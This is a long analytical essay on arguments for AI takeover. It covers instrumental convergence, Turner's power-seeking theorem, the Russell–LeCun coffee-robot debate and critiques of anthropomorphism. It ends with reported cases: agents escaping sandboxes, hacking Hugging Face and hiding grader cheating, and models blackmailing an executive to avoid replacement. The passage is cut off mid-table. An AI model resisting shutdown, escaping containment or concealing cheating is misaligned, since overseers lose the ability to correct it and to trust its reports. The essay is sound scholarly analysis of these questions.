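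So the second premise depends on how training works in practice, and its defenders offer two main reasons for concern. The first is that developers may reward the wrong thing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to run medical trials. The second is that developers may reward the right thing, but the system may learn something else that happened to earn the same reward. Thorstad mentions a game-playing agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in places with plenty of keys, it kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

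### Why different goals call for the same steps

The third premise comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that very different AI systems would have some of the same drives. Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 as instrumental convergence. His list contains surviving, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and gaining resources. An agent could want these things only because they help it achieve its other goals. As Russell puts it, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A machine that wants more paperclips also has reason to stop anybody from changing its goal, because it would make fewer paperclips if it no longer wanted them.

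Tarsney suggests that most of these can be understood as forms of power, by which he means the ability to influence what happens. An agent that survives has more options than one that no longer exists, because it can act as well as do nothing. Free information similarly leaves an agent's existing options open, because the agent can always ignore what it has learned.

There are exceptions. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes an agent that wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving its own mind would delay the milk. An agent can also have reason to change its goals. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review*, it might make itself always honour contracts, so that others would be more willing to deal with it. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler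 (2025), disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals at all.

There is a larger gap between the third premise, which is about what would be useful to an agent, and the conclusion, which is about what the agent would do. Thorstad admits that money would help with many of his goals, but says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow similarly points out that becoming a billionaire would be useful to most people, but few try because it takes a lot of time and they would probably fail. Even people who pursue money or influence very rarely try to rule the world.

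For Thorstad, then, the argument has to show that many intelligent agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity, which is a much stronger claim than its defenders usually support. A system with slightly wrong goals, such as one that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, would be misaligned but would have no reason to overthrow anybody. To be dangerous, an agent would have to give human control so little weight that almost any other gain outweighed it.

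### Understanding an order and sharing its purpose

Hinton's example of an AI that gets rid of people to reduce carbon dioxide fits the argument well. The order is harmless, and the AI could act this way without any ill will, simply because people cause the emissions. If people tried to switch it off, they would give it a second reason to remove them, since it could not finish the task once it was off. According to Ma, Hinton also worries that an AI would act to ensure its own survival so that it could finish what it had been told to do.

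Hinton's "really smart" system understands what the order was for. This improves on the paperclip story, in which a machine can outwit humanity but seems unable to understand a simple request. Today's language models are good at working out what people mean. Thorstad asked one of OpenAI's older models, GPT-4o, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving every human tumours. The model refused and said that the purpose of curing cancer was to save lives and prevent suffering.

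But a system can understand an intention without sharing it. A con artist understands what his victims want and uses that to take their money. Similarly, if training had taught a system to seek the lowest possible reading on a carbon dioxide meter, it might go on doing so while being able to describe the better world its owner had in mind. Understanding could even make such a system more dangerous, because it could predict which of its plans people would object to and hide those plans.

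Hinton thinks that greater intelligence might make people safer if an AI's main concern were their well-being, which at present it is not. A cleverer machine is less likely to make the mistake of the sorcerer's broom, but whether it does what people meant depends on its goals.

GPT-4o's answer is somewhat reassuring about goals as well as understanding, because the model applied the moral reasons to its own imaginary conduct. The reassurance is limited, because training rewards models for answers that people approve of, and a model gives up nothing by refusing in a conversation. Experiments that give an agent real tools and a reason to misbehave are a better test.

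### A theorem about staying switched on

Omohundro and Bostrom argued informally for instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove some of it, partly to answer LeCun and other critics who suspected that the worry was only anthropomorphism.

Suppose that an agent can either accept being shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. Nobody knows which of the four outcomes the agent values most. If each is equally likely to be its favorite, staying on is the best choice three times in four, because three of the four outcomes can be reached only by staying on. If staying on offered 99 outcomes instead of three, it would be the best choice 99 times in 100.

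The agent in this example has no fear of death and would choose shutdown if it valued that outcome most. Usually it values another outcome more, because shutdown is only one of several possibilities.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for a Markov decision process, a simple mathematical model of an agent's surroundings. It consists of states, actions that move the agent from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy gets the agent as much reward as possible. In this model, shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave.

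The proof doesn't need to assume that every set of rewards is equally likely. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best place for the agent to end up, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for another state where the agent could stay for ever makes that other state better than shutdown. Every arrangement of the rewards that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so arrangements that favour shutdown can never be in the majority. This holds for agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run.

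The paper also gives power an exact definition. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *V*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect from that state onwards and *R*(*s*) is the reward for the state itself. The average is over all the goals that the agent might have. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much future rewards count compared with immediate ones. The definition subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent cannot influence where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit when the agent looks far ahead.

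If the reward for each state is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average reward for staying there. A state from which the agent can settle in the better of two places has a power of 2/3, because the higher of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average. In this sense, options are valuable even before anybody knows what the agent will use them for.

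Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. If the player moves towards a nearby ghost, the game ends, but moving in any other direction leaves thousands of possibilities open. So for most ways of scoring the game, including ones completely unlike the original, the best policy is to avoid the ghost.

The theorem covers only optimal policies in a world with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal, and they usually see only part of their surroundings. The result is also about avoiding shutdown, which is very different from ruling over people. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would also gather resources at the expense of others. They write that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why agents that seek power in their sense would disempower anybody else.

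Thorstad objects to counting states this way. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a huge network of states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, and can only move between harmless activities such as counting sheep. Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, so by the logic of the theorem most agents should want to go there. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make agents safe. If they wouldn't, because one way of counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states was a poor guide to what agents would do.

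The second possibility is far more plausible. A sensible agent would care how different the outcomes were, and counting them cannot show that. This weakens the theorem as a prediction about real systems, but an agent with an unfinished task still has the ordinary reason to avoid being switched off.

### Goals do not come at random

The three-in-four figure assumes that the agent's values are random. Thorstad's main complaint is that developers do not choose goals at random. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. A mathematician can easily swap the two numbers and describe somebody who would rather rob her, but that does not mean Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options would make most of the possible rearrangements favour a crime, but it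 would not make him more likely to commit one.

Thorstad thinks the same is true of an AI that has learned from large amounts of human writing and can understand moral reasons. Even training that is far from perfect may make most of the terrible goals very unlikely. He accepts that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal, as the agent with the keys did. But he points out that the examples often involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to an error that would cause a catastrophe.

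The strongest reply is that the argument doesn't require random goals, only some capable agents that pursue a goal over a long period and give too little weight to human control. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but add that it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár extended this work to trained agents in 2023. None of this shows how often training would produce agents that seek power in harmful ways.

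Gallow mentions the worry about training only in passing. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that an AI's desires are random, and asks what an imaginary superintelligence called Sia would then choose. If Sia faces a single choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one would kill everybody. When she has more options or makes a series of choices, Gallow finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that rely less on chance, to keep her present desires, and to leave herself more choices later.

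The last tendency resembles the shutdown example. In one of Gallow's cases, Sia can take today's prize or wait to see tomorrow's, and the game ends as soon as she takes one. She will probably wait, because only one of her possible plans involves taking the first prize. But favoring more choices doesn't always mean favoring survival. Gallow also imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Because roulette leads to more possible choices, she is more likely to play it than to take the safe option if her desires are random.

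This is an odd game, and in most real situations a working system has more options than a switched-off one. But Gallow is right that a tendency can be real and still be little help in predicting what a system will do. People asked to name a number between one and a billion would be more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anybody would say either. Likewise, Sia might be more likely to attack humanity than to take up gardening without being at all likely to attack. Gallow concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that a superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

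*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to answer Gallow without assuming how likely different goals are. It treats people's ability to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent, whatever its goal. But it concedes that predicting what the agent will do requires knowing the size of an incentive, not just its direction. That seems right, since drivers who are late for work have an incentive to run every red light, but most of them still stop.

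### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument uses "intelligence" in two ways. To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, meaning the whole range of human abilities and more. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could have any goal. But people can reflect on their goals and change them, so a machine with general intelligence should be able to too.

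Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent program that plays the board game Go. In stories about AI takeover, the program realises that it could bribe its opponent with money from a bank robbery, that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never seems to realise that winning by skill is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things are more important than Go. If the program can think about things outside the game, such as the electricity supply, they ask, what stops it from thinking about whether winning is worth the harm?

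The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could think about all of this, but it would judge its goal by the standard it has, which is the goal itself. Suppose a paperclip-making machine considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. It will compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, and so it will almost always keep its present goal.

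Häggström thinks this would not be a failure of intelligence. If "bad" means "leads to fewer victories at Go", then killing everybody is not bad. An intelligent machine avoids false beliefs, so it would not believe that killing everybody is bad. He compares the machine's determination to that of a drug addict who robs his old mother to pay for heroin.

Häggström describes special cases in which the machine would change its goal. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine would agree, but only because doing so would result in more paperclips.

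This answer is good if the machine has one clear final goal, but less convincing otherwise. Häggström himself says it is debatable whether humans have final goals. People often discover what they value by thinking about it, trying things and changing their minds. A language model trained on human writing might be more like them than like the paperclip machine.

An older philosophical disagreement also lies behind this one. Immanuel Kant thought that a more rational being would see more clearly what is right and would be more strongly moved to do it. David Hume thought that a belief could not move anybody to act without some desire. If Kant was right, and there are moral truths that a machine could discover, a superintelligence might correct its own goals. Häggström leaves this possibility open but does not think it removes the danger.

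Moral insight might not protect people either. Müller and Cannon mention some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and say that a superintelligence might accept them. They also agree that a highly capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage. So even if they are right about the word "intelligence", people would still need to know what goals a powerful system has.

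### How much power is within reach

Tarsney accepts some of Gallow's and Thorstad's criticism but thinks instrumental convergence contains an important truth. He imagines an agent with random goals that always chooses whatever it expects to serve them best, and compares the possible futures that each choice makes available. If one choice allows everything that another does and something more, the agent is more likely to take the first. If a choice improves the agent's prospects in *every* direction, as gaining a large amount of money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to take it and will even accept some risk to do so.

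Real choices are seldom like this, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two kinds of power. It can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other three equally likely. Or it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, which leaves each of the others a one-in-six chance.

Which is better depends on what the agent wants. An agent that would be happy with any outcome except one should rule out the bad one, because it is then certain to be satisfied, whereas raising the chance of a good outcome to a half would give it only a five-in-six chance. An agent that wants only one outcome should raise the chance of that outcome to a half, since ruling out one of the others would give it only a one-in-three chance. Without knowing the agent's goals, nobody can rank the two choices by power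 in a way that predicts which one it will make. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of choices by power could avoid this problem.

He argues that in a world like today's, even the most powerful person cannot control everything, and seeking power is risky and closes off other options, such as a quiet private life. If AI agents live in a world like that, we may learn little about how they will behave from the fact that power is useful. But if an agent had a good chance of gaining near-total power, it could bring about almost any outcome it liked, and almost any goal would give it a reason to try. The exceptions would be agents that expected to do very well without power, or that would have to give up too much to seek it.

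The argument therefore depends on how strong AI is compared with everyone who might resist it. Good behaviour from a weak system is also limited evidence of how a strong one would behave, because a system that never tries to seize power when it would fail may have decent values or may have no reason to try yet.

Tarsney adds that seeking power does not always mean taking it from somebody else. If friends are ordering pizza and each would happily accept any toppings another suggested, they all have complete power over the pizza at once. People compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. An AI that wanted what people want, or always deferred to them, could become very powerful without reducing their control.

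### One goal or a hundred

Amodei agrees that AI systems could get out of control, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* he objects to the classic argument's hidden assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers have found that models are far more psychologically complex. Pretraining on human writing gives them a wide range of humanlike motives and personas. If he is right, a paperclip maximiser is a poor model of the systems that companies are building.

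Eliezer Yudkowsky, who put forward an early form of the argument in 2008, replied that the number of goals makes no difference. He said writers use a machine with one goal as their example because it is easier to explain. In his view, a superintelligence that pursued both paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous.

Yudkowsky's reasoning depends on how much the machine gains from having more of each thing it wants. Suppose it wants paperclips, staples and giant clocks, but gains almost nothing from more clocks after the first thousand or more staples after the first million. If more paperclips are still worth having, the machine will use everything that is left to make them, and from the outside it will look much as if it had wanted only paperclips. Some of Amodei's other critics add that a mind's complexity is mostly a way of coping with its limitations,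 and expect complexity to matter less as AI becomes more capable.

The reply is strong if all hundred wants are for *more* of something. It is much weaker if one of them is for people to remain able to stop the machine, and the machine will not trade this away for any number of paperclips. Thorstad's reason for not robbing banks is of this kind, since it doesn't depend on his already having enough money. Yudkowsky is right that having many motives would not by itself make an AI safe, but Amodei is also right that it matters what the motives are.

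Tarsney argues that if we knew nothing about an agent, we would have no more reason to expect it to dislike seeking power for its own sake than to expect the opposite. But developers can know more, because they can try to train this dislike into a model and then test whether it is there. Amodei does not assume they will succeed. He thinks a model could pick up the habit of seeking power as part of a persona, or from the many science fiction stories in which an AI rebels.

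## Whether the fear reads human desires into machines

Amodei thinks an AI model might learn to seek power from stories in which machines rebel. Pinker and LeCun suspect that people learned to fear AI from the same stories. They think people expect a clever machine to be ambitious because cleverness and ambition go together in humans, and that the two go together only because of how humans evolved. If they are right, the case for an AI takeover fails regardless of how capable AI is or how well people could contain it.

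### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker makes this argument in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which comes from his 2018 book. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, he writes, but "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and gathering resources because natural selection is a competition. He argues that an AI designed by engineers could just as easily think like the shmoos, creatures in an old American comic strip that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat. Pinker compares the fear of AI to the fear that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will one day swoop down and carry off cattle.

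In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador added evidence from animals in a Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that intelligence helps an animal survive, as horns and claws do, but "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". Female Asian elephants are among the cleverest animals on Earth, and they live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy. Male elephants often fight for dominance, because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans are also very clever but live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that the wish to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

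This is good evidence against the idea, which Turing seems roughly to have assumed, that a machine would want to rule just because it was clever. But most people who now warn of an AI takeover reject that idea too. Pinker's claim that intelligence does not supply goals is nearly the same as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers from it that a brilliant machine need not have bad goals, and Bostrom infers that it need not have good ones. Both are right, so nobody can use the claim to decide how worried to be.

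One species can also lose control of its life to another without any contest for dominance. People who felt no hostility toward orangutans have cleared much of the apes' forest for timber and palm oil.

### The robot that fetches coffee

LeCun shared the article online, and several well-known researchers argued about it in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. It began when a reader, Elliot Olds, objected that the people who worry about AI do not assume it has an instinct for power. Olds wrote that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because it could not make money while off.

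Stuart Russell then described a simple mathematical model in which a robot receives a reward only for fetching coffee. A person nearby has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The robot's best plan is to press the button. Russell stressed that the robot would not have to hate anybody, want power or have an instinct for survival.

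For example, suppose the coffee is worth 1 and the person has a one-in-100 chance of switching the robot off. The robot's average reward is 0.99 if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. The gain is only 0.01, but nothing in the robot's reward counts against pressing the button.

LeCun replied that he understood the argument, which is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead, so it has a reason to protect itself. Russell had earlier told *Vanity Fair* that people had explained this to LeCun "in very simple terms". LeCun answered that the reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and its owner can then turn it off. He also thought that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give an extremely powerful machine an open-ended goal with no safeguards, or to leave no way to add them later. Cars without brakes would kill people too, he wrote,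 but nobody is stupid enough to leave them out. If all this failed, he argued, people could still attack the machine physically or build another one to stop it.

The answer about delivering the coffee works for a single cup but not for Olds's example, since there is always more money to make.

The answer about safeguards is better, and it works in the numerical example. If the robot loses more than 0.01 for harming a person, it does best to leave the person alone. But it could still lock the kitchen door or disable its own off switch, because the penalty covers only harm. Zador unintentionally gave an example of this when he wrote that an all-powerful robot would have no need to kill anybody, because it could put an impenetrable force field around the switch. Russell pointed out that researchers are also trying to avoid a robot nobody can switch off. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought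 there were too many such exceptions for designers to list them all, and that companies would rush to make money from AI before it was safe enough.

Zador also doubted that killing people would be a sensible way to protect a coffee delivery, since people would fight back. Russell replied that he had only said what was best in the model he had defined. Zador then compared Russell's solution to answering a puzzle that asks for two numbers that add up to 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural choice. Russell's defence is fair, but it makes his claim a modest one. The model proves that a machine could attack somebody without any human emotion, but not how often real machines would.

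Russell argued that people had already been stupid enough to give a powerful machine the wrong goal, because social media companies had built systems to maximise clicks. LeCun, who worked for Facebook, said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a measure about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong goal into a system that reached billions of people. But it also supports LeCun, because the company noticed the problem and was able to change the goal, since the system had no means of resisting. The coffee robot example is meant to show why a more capable system might resist such a change.

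Bengio concluded that the dispute came down to whether people could solve the problem of misaligned goals. He suggested that perhaps a 99.9% chance of success satisfied LeCun and Zador but not Russell. By that point they were arguing about engineering and how much risk to accept. LeCun had said in his article that a machine would have no drive to dominate. In his comments, he granted that a badly designed machine could be dangerous without that drive, but he didn't expect anybody to build such a machine.

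### What the critics of August 2026 objected to

The charge of anthropomorphism came back after the break-in at Hugging Face. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, by the popular podcaster Patel (2026), retold two long technical reports on the incident as a story about three secret civilisations of AI agents. It compared one agent to Philip of Macedon and described others as "giddy with excitement" when they found they could exchange messages.

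The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Dwarkesh Patel's account of the agents dangerously misleading, in a post reprinted in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026). Seth wrote that the agents do not experience, want, assume or figure out anything, and that they cannot die because they were never alive. In his view, they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". Seth thought that Patel's language distracted people from OpenAI's careless testing, made it harder to understand why the agents had acted as they did, and would encourage calls for AI rights. Marcus agreed, and warned against getting lost in anthropomorphism.

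Ahmed (2026), an editor at Fortune, had already made a similar complaint about the phrase "going rogue". *The Ghost in the Grammar* (Costa, 2026) found that technical reports on AI safety also attribute intent to the models being tested. The economist Christian Catalini wrote that the agents had not wanted to escape. He said there was "no evil intent" and that they were solving the problem they had been trained on again and again (quoted in Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, 2026).

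These critics and the people they criticise often run together three claims about AI:

- AI is conscious, so that there is something it feels like to be an AI system.
- AI has a built-in drive to rule, as some animals have a drive to dominate others.
- AI behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, so that when one method fails it tries another.

The case for fearing an AI takeover doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. Russell's robot presses the button whether or not it feels anything, and a conscious machine might be friendly. Seth may be right that today's agents feel nothing, though Goedecke replies in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that nobody knows whether an artificial mind could be conscious.

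A built-in drive to rule would be dangerous, but the coffee robot shows that a machine could do harm without one. The argument therefore depends only on the claim about behaviour. Catalini comes close to accepting that claim. A system that solves the problem it was trained on by a method nobody wanted is what Russell fears.

### Water, iron filings and a headless frog

Seth's comparison suggests that even the claim about behaviour might be an illusion. Water on a hillside looks as if it were trying to reach the valley, but at each point it only moves downhill. If it runs into a hollow, it stays there, even when a much lower valley lies just beyond the rim, because it would have to go up first. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay, has a similar example of a rock sliding down a slope. The laws of motion, gravity and friction predict the rock's path very precisely, so saying that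 the rock wants to get to the bottom would add nothing.

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James tried to distinguish this sort of movement from purposeful movement by comparing iron filings with Romeo. The filings fly towards a magnet, but if somebody covers the magnet with a card, they press against the card for ever and never go round it. If somebody builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, he climbs over it or finds another way to reach her. The filings have a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way. With Romeo, James writes, "it is the end which is fixed", and the path can change as much as it needs to.

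James took this flexibility as the mark of a mind, which may be too generous. He also describes an experiment on a headless frog. When acid irritated its right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. When the experimenters cut off that foot, the frog often used the left one instead. Some physiologists saw this as evidence of purpose. It is hard to believe that a headless frog had anything in mind, but its behaviour was still flexible, so anyone who wanted to keep the acid on its knee would have had to account for both feet.

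A chess program is flexible in the same way. If its opponent attacks its queen, the program may move the queen, take the attacker, put another piece in between or threaten something more valuable. If the opponent rules out one of these, the program will find another. We can see that the queen is very hard to take without thinking that the program is fond of it.

But a chess program does nothing to stop its opponent from unplugging it, because it only calculates chess moves. A system can be very flexible about one thing and completely passive about everything else. This limits the argument from behaviour, which requires more than an AI that acts as if it had some goal. The AI must also respond flexibly to the people and computers around it, including anyone who might switch it off.

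AI agents have a much wider range than chess programs. When one of their commands fails, the model can suggest another. According to Patel, when OpenAI gave its agents tasks that seemed to need the internet but ran them in sandboxes without access, they tried to hack their way out. This looks much more like Romeo finding another way to Juliet when a wall blocks him than like iron filings stuck against a card that separates them from a magnet.

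### When it is useful to talk about what a machine wants

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a practical answer to the question of when people should talk this way. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move:

- The physical stance means following the electricity through the circuits. This would work in principle but would take for ever.
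- The design stance means following the program's instructions, on the assumption that the machine works as designed.
- The intentional stance means deciding what information and goals the computer has, working out the most sensible move, and expecting it to make that one.

In 1971 the best chess computers were already too complex for their own designers to predict by following the program. A human player's best chance was to treat the machine as an intelligent opponent, and a player who refused to treat it as if it had goals would have to accept losing. Dennett did not claim that the machine really had beliefs and desires. He said that people could call them "belief-analogues" and make exactly the same predictions. It also didn't matter whether the computer was conscious.

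By this standard, it makes sense to say that a chess program wants to protect its queen, because hardly anybody could predict its moves otherwise. Physics already predicts where water will go, so it is pointless to say that water wants to reach the valley.

OpenAI's agents are an even better example, because some of what they did makes sense only in light of something false. Patel reports that they had found a way to get the secret codes that would earn them a pass. OpenAI's grading program checked only whether the codes were correct, but the agents acted as if it would also check for cheating. They kept looking for ways to tamper with their records and make their answers look honest. The way the grading program really worked can't explain this, because the check they were trying to get past did not exist.

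There are two reasons for caution. The intentional stance works only as long as the system is fairly rational, and language models still make strange mistakes. The agents' own words are also unreliable evidence. Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, points out that the reasoning a model writes down is not always what produced its answer. Several studies have found that models make up plausible reasons afterwards. So the agent that wrote "Sacrifice rational" in its log, as Axios reports, may have stopped working for a different reason. Changing the agents' situation and observing what they do would be more informative. If researchers told the agents that nobody would check how they had found their answers, and the cover-up stopped, that would be strong evidence that the agents had been covering up because they expected to be checked.

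It is harder to know whether a pattern like this would continue in a situation nobody has tested. Dennett's later essay *True Believers* describes two views of what it means to have a belief. One is that it is an objective fact about what is inside somebody, like being infected with a virus. The other is that it is more like having style or talent, which is partly a matter of interpretation. The difference hardly matters for predicting chess moves, but it matters more for an AI that may one day have far more power than it had in testing, because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour at first and different behaviour later. The game-playing agent that collected keys instead of opening chests had, until then, looked exactly like an agent that wanted to open chests.

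### Whether human words hide human mistakes

Patel defended himself in an addendum to his essay. Gizmodo's *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* quotes his argument that he would not hesitate to call an alien species a civilisation if it behaved like these agents, and that nobody could make sense of the behaviour without talking about intention and collaboration. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with the essay, told Axios that the agents were not human but that it was extremely hard to describe what had happened except in human terms.

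Dennett also imagined visiting an alien planet. He thought that explaining the inhabitants' behaviour by their beliefs and desires would be harmless anthropomorphism, as long as the visitors assumed only that the aliens took in information and acted sensibly on it. The visitors would have no reason to assume that the aliens shared any human feelings. Patel went well beyond this. It would have been true and useful to write only that the agents worked together and tried to hide their cheating. Seth was right to object to Patel's statement that one agent was "delighted" by its "underground brotherhood", because it predicts nothing and suggests an inner life that nobody has found.

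Seth's worry that such language hides OpenAI's mistakes is also reasonable. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* compares the system to a pinball machine and points out that its builders turned off the safety mechanisms, set some impossible tasks and left a route to the internet. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Belgian university VUB, noted that OpenAI itself had encouraged people to see the models as the main actors, which was convenient for the company.

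But people can talk about an agent's goals and still blame the company. As Goedecke points out, if overenthusiastic OpenAI interns had hacked Hugging Face, people could hold OpenAI responsible without denying that the interns had minds. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a post on LessWrong, mocks those who blame the whole incident on bad engineering. It compares them to people who say that of course dragons will burn down the town if nobody chains them properly, as if that made keeping dragons a good idea.

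Dennett also thought that people could switch between stances at will. For example, a chess player treats the computer as an opponent, while the person who redesigns it studies the program. OpenAI's engineers need both stances. They have to examine the software and their own decisions to find out why the sandbox failed, but to build a better one they also have to ask what an agent with a blocked task would try next. An engineer who thought of agents as water would look for leaks, but one who thought of them as prisoners would also ask what they could make from the things in the cell. So Seth's comparison could hide a design fault as easily as Patel's.

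### Motives copied from human writing

Unlike most things that people treat as human, language models have something human in them, because they learn from human writing, which is full of ambition, rivalry and the fear of death.

In 2023 Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London and two colleagues suggested in the journal *Nature* that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. They gave the example of a game in which the user asks questions to guess what object the chatbot is thinking of. A person would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot need not, so if the user asks it to generate its final answer again, it may name a different object that also fits everything it has said. In the same way, a chatbot that begs not to be switched off may be playing a character who is afraid to die, without being afraid itself. Shanahan and his colleagues still saw a danger, because a model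 playing such a character can do the same damage as if the fear were real, provided it can send emails or spend money.

Newport cites research showing that a model is more likely to write like a science fiction villain if the prompt mentions that it is an AI, and less likely if its training data contains no stories about such villains. Newport thinks this is a reason not to be frightened by the sinister remarks in the agents' logs. That is sensible, but it is less reassuring about the agents' commands, because software carries out a command the same way whatever story it came from.

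This weakens the argument from evolution. Pinker, LeCun and Zador wrote before ChatGPT and assumed that an AI would have human motives only if it had evolved as humans did or if someone deliberately built them in. A language model doesn't compete with rivals or for mates, but it learned from the writing of people who did. Developers may also give a model some of the traits that make ambition dangerous through training, without any need for evolution. According to Patel, OpenAI was training the model to work with other agents and to keep trying even when a task seemed impossible.

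Imitation also complicates the case for the fear, because people write about loyalty, guilt and keeping promises too. A model that has learned all of this may not behave much like Russell's robot. Goedecke notes that some of OpenAI's agents argued with the others or refused to cooperate, which he thinks is easier to explain if agents are broadly like people. Copied motives may also be unstable. If a different prompt brings out a different character, an AI that talks about conquest in one conversation may have no such motive in the next. A takeover would presumably need many agents to stick to a plan for a long time.

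Goedecke also mentions that some agents let others persuade them to sacrifice themselves for the group. An animal's fear of death would have made this less likely. One would expect this behavior from a system that keeps running only to get something done and gives way when others can do it better, but also from one that has learned from thousands of stories about heroes. The logs alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

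So the charge of anthropomorphism is strong against anyone who thinks intelligence must bring ambition, or who reads joy and grief into a log file. It doesn't apply to Russell's argument, which relies on neither idea. It is also weaker against claims about language models than against claims about any earlier machine, because developers trained language models to imitate people. Anyone who expected a chess program to be ambitious because people are would be confused, but the same expectation of a language model could be right or wrong, and they would have to test the model to find out.

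## What AI systems have done without being asked

Since 2025, researchers have run many tests in which a model can gain something by behaving badly, though nobody asks it to. In one of the two best-known experiments, models blackmailed a man who was about to replace them. In the other, they got around a program that was about to stop them. Critics replied that the researchers had designed the tests in a way that made the behaviour almost certain. Then, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked a real company without anyone having planned it.

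### Blackmail in a staged office

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and other developers. Each model played Alex, an agent that looked after the email of an invented company. Alex could read every message and send its own without approval. In the main version, its instructions also gave it the goal of serving American interests. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was going to shut Alex down later that day and replace it with a system that had a more global outlook, and that he was having an affair.

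Most of the models blackmailed Johnson, though nobody had told them to. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each did so in 96 of 100 runs, and GPT-4o did so in 15. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in none, but a small addition to its instructions raised that to 12.

The researchers then removed one motive at a time. In one version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities, so only the model's continued operation was at stake. In another, the emails guaranteed the model would not be replaced, but the company's plans clashed with the model's goal, and someone claiming to be from a rival firm asked for secret documents. The table gives results for eight of the models, as a percentage of runs.

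| Model | Blackmail, with a clash of goals and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with the threat only | Leaked documents, with the clash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
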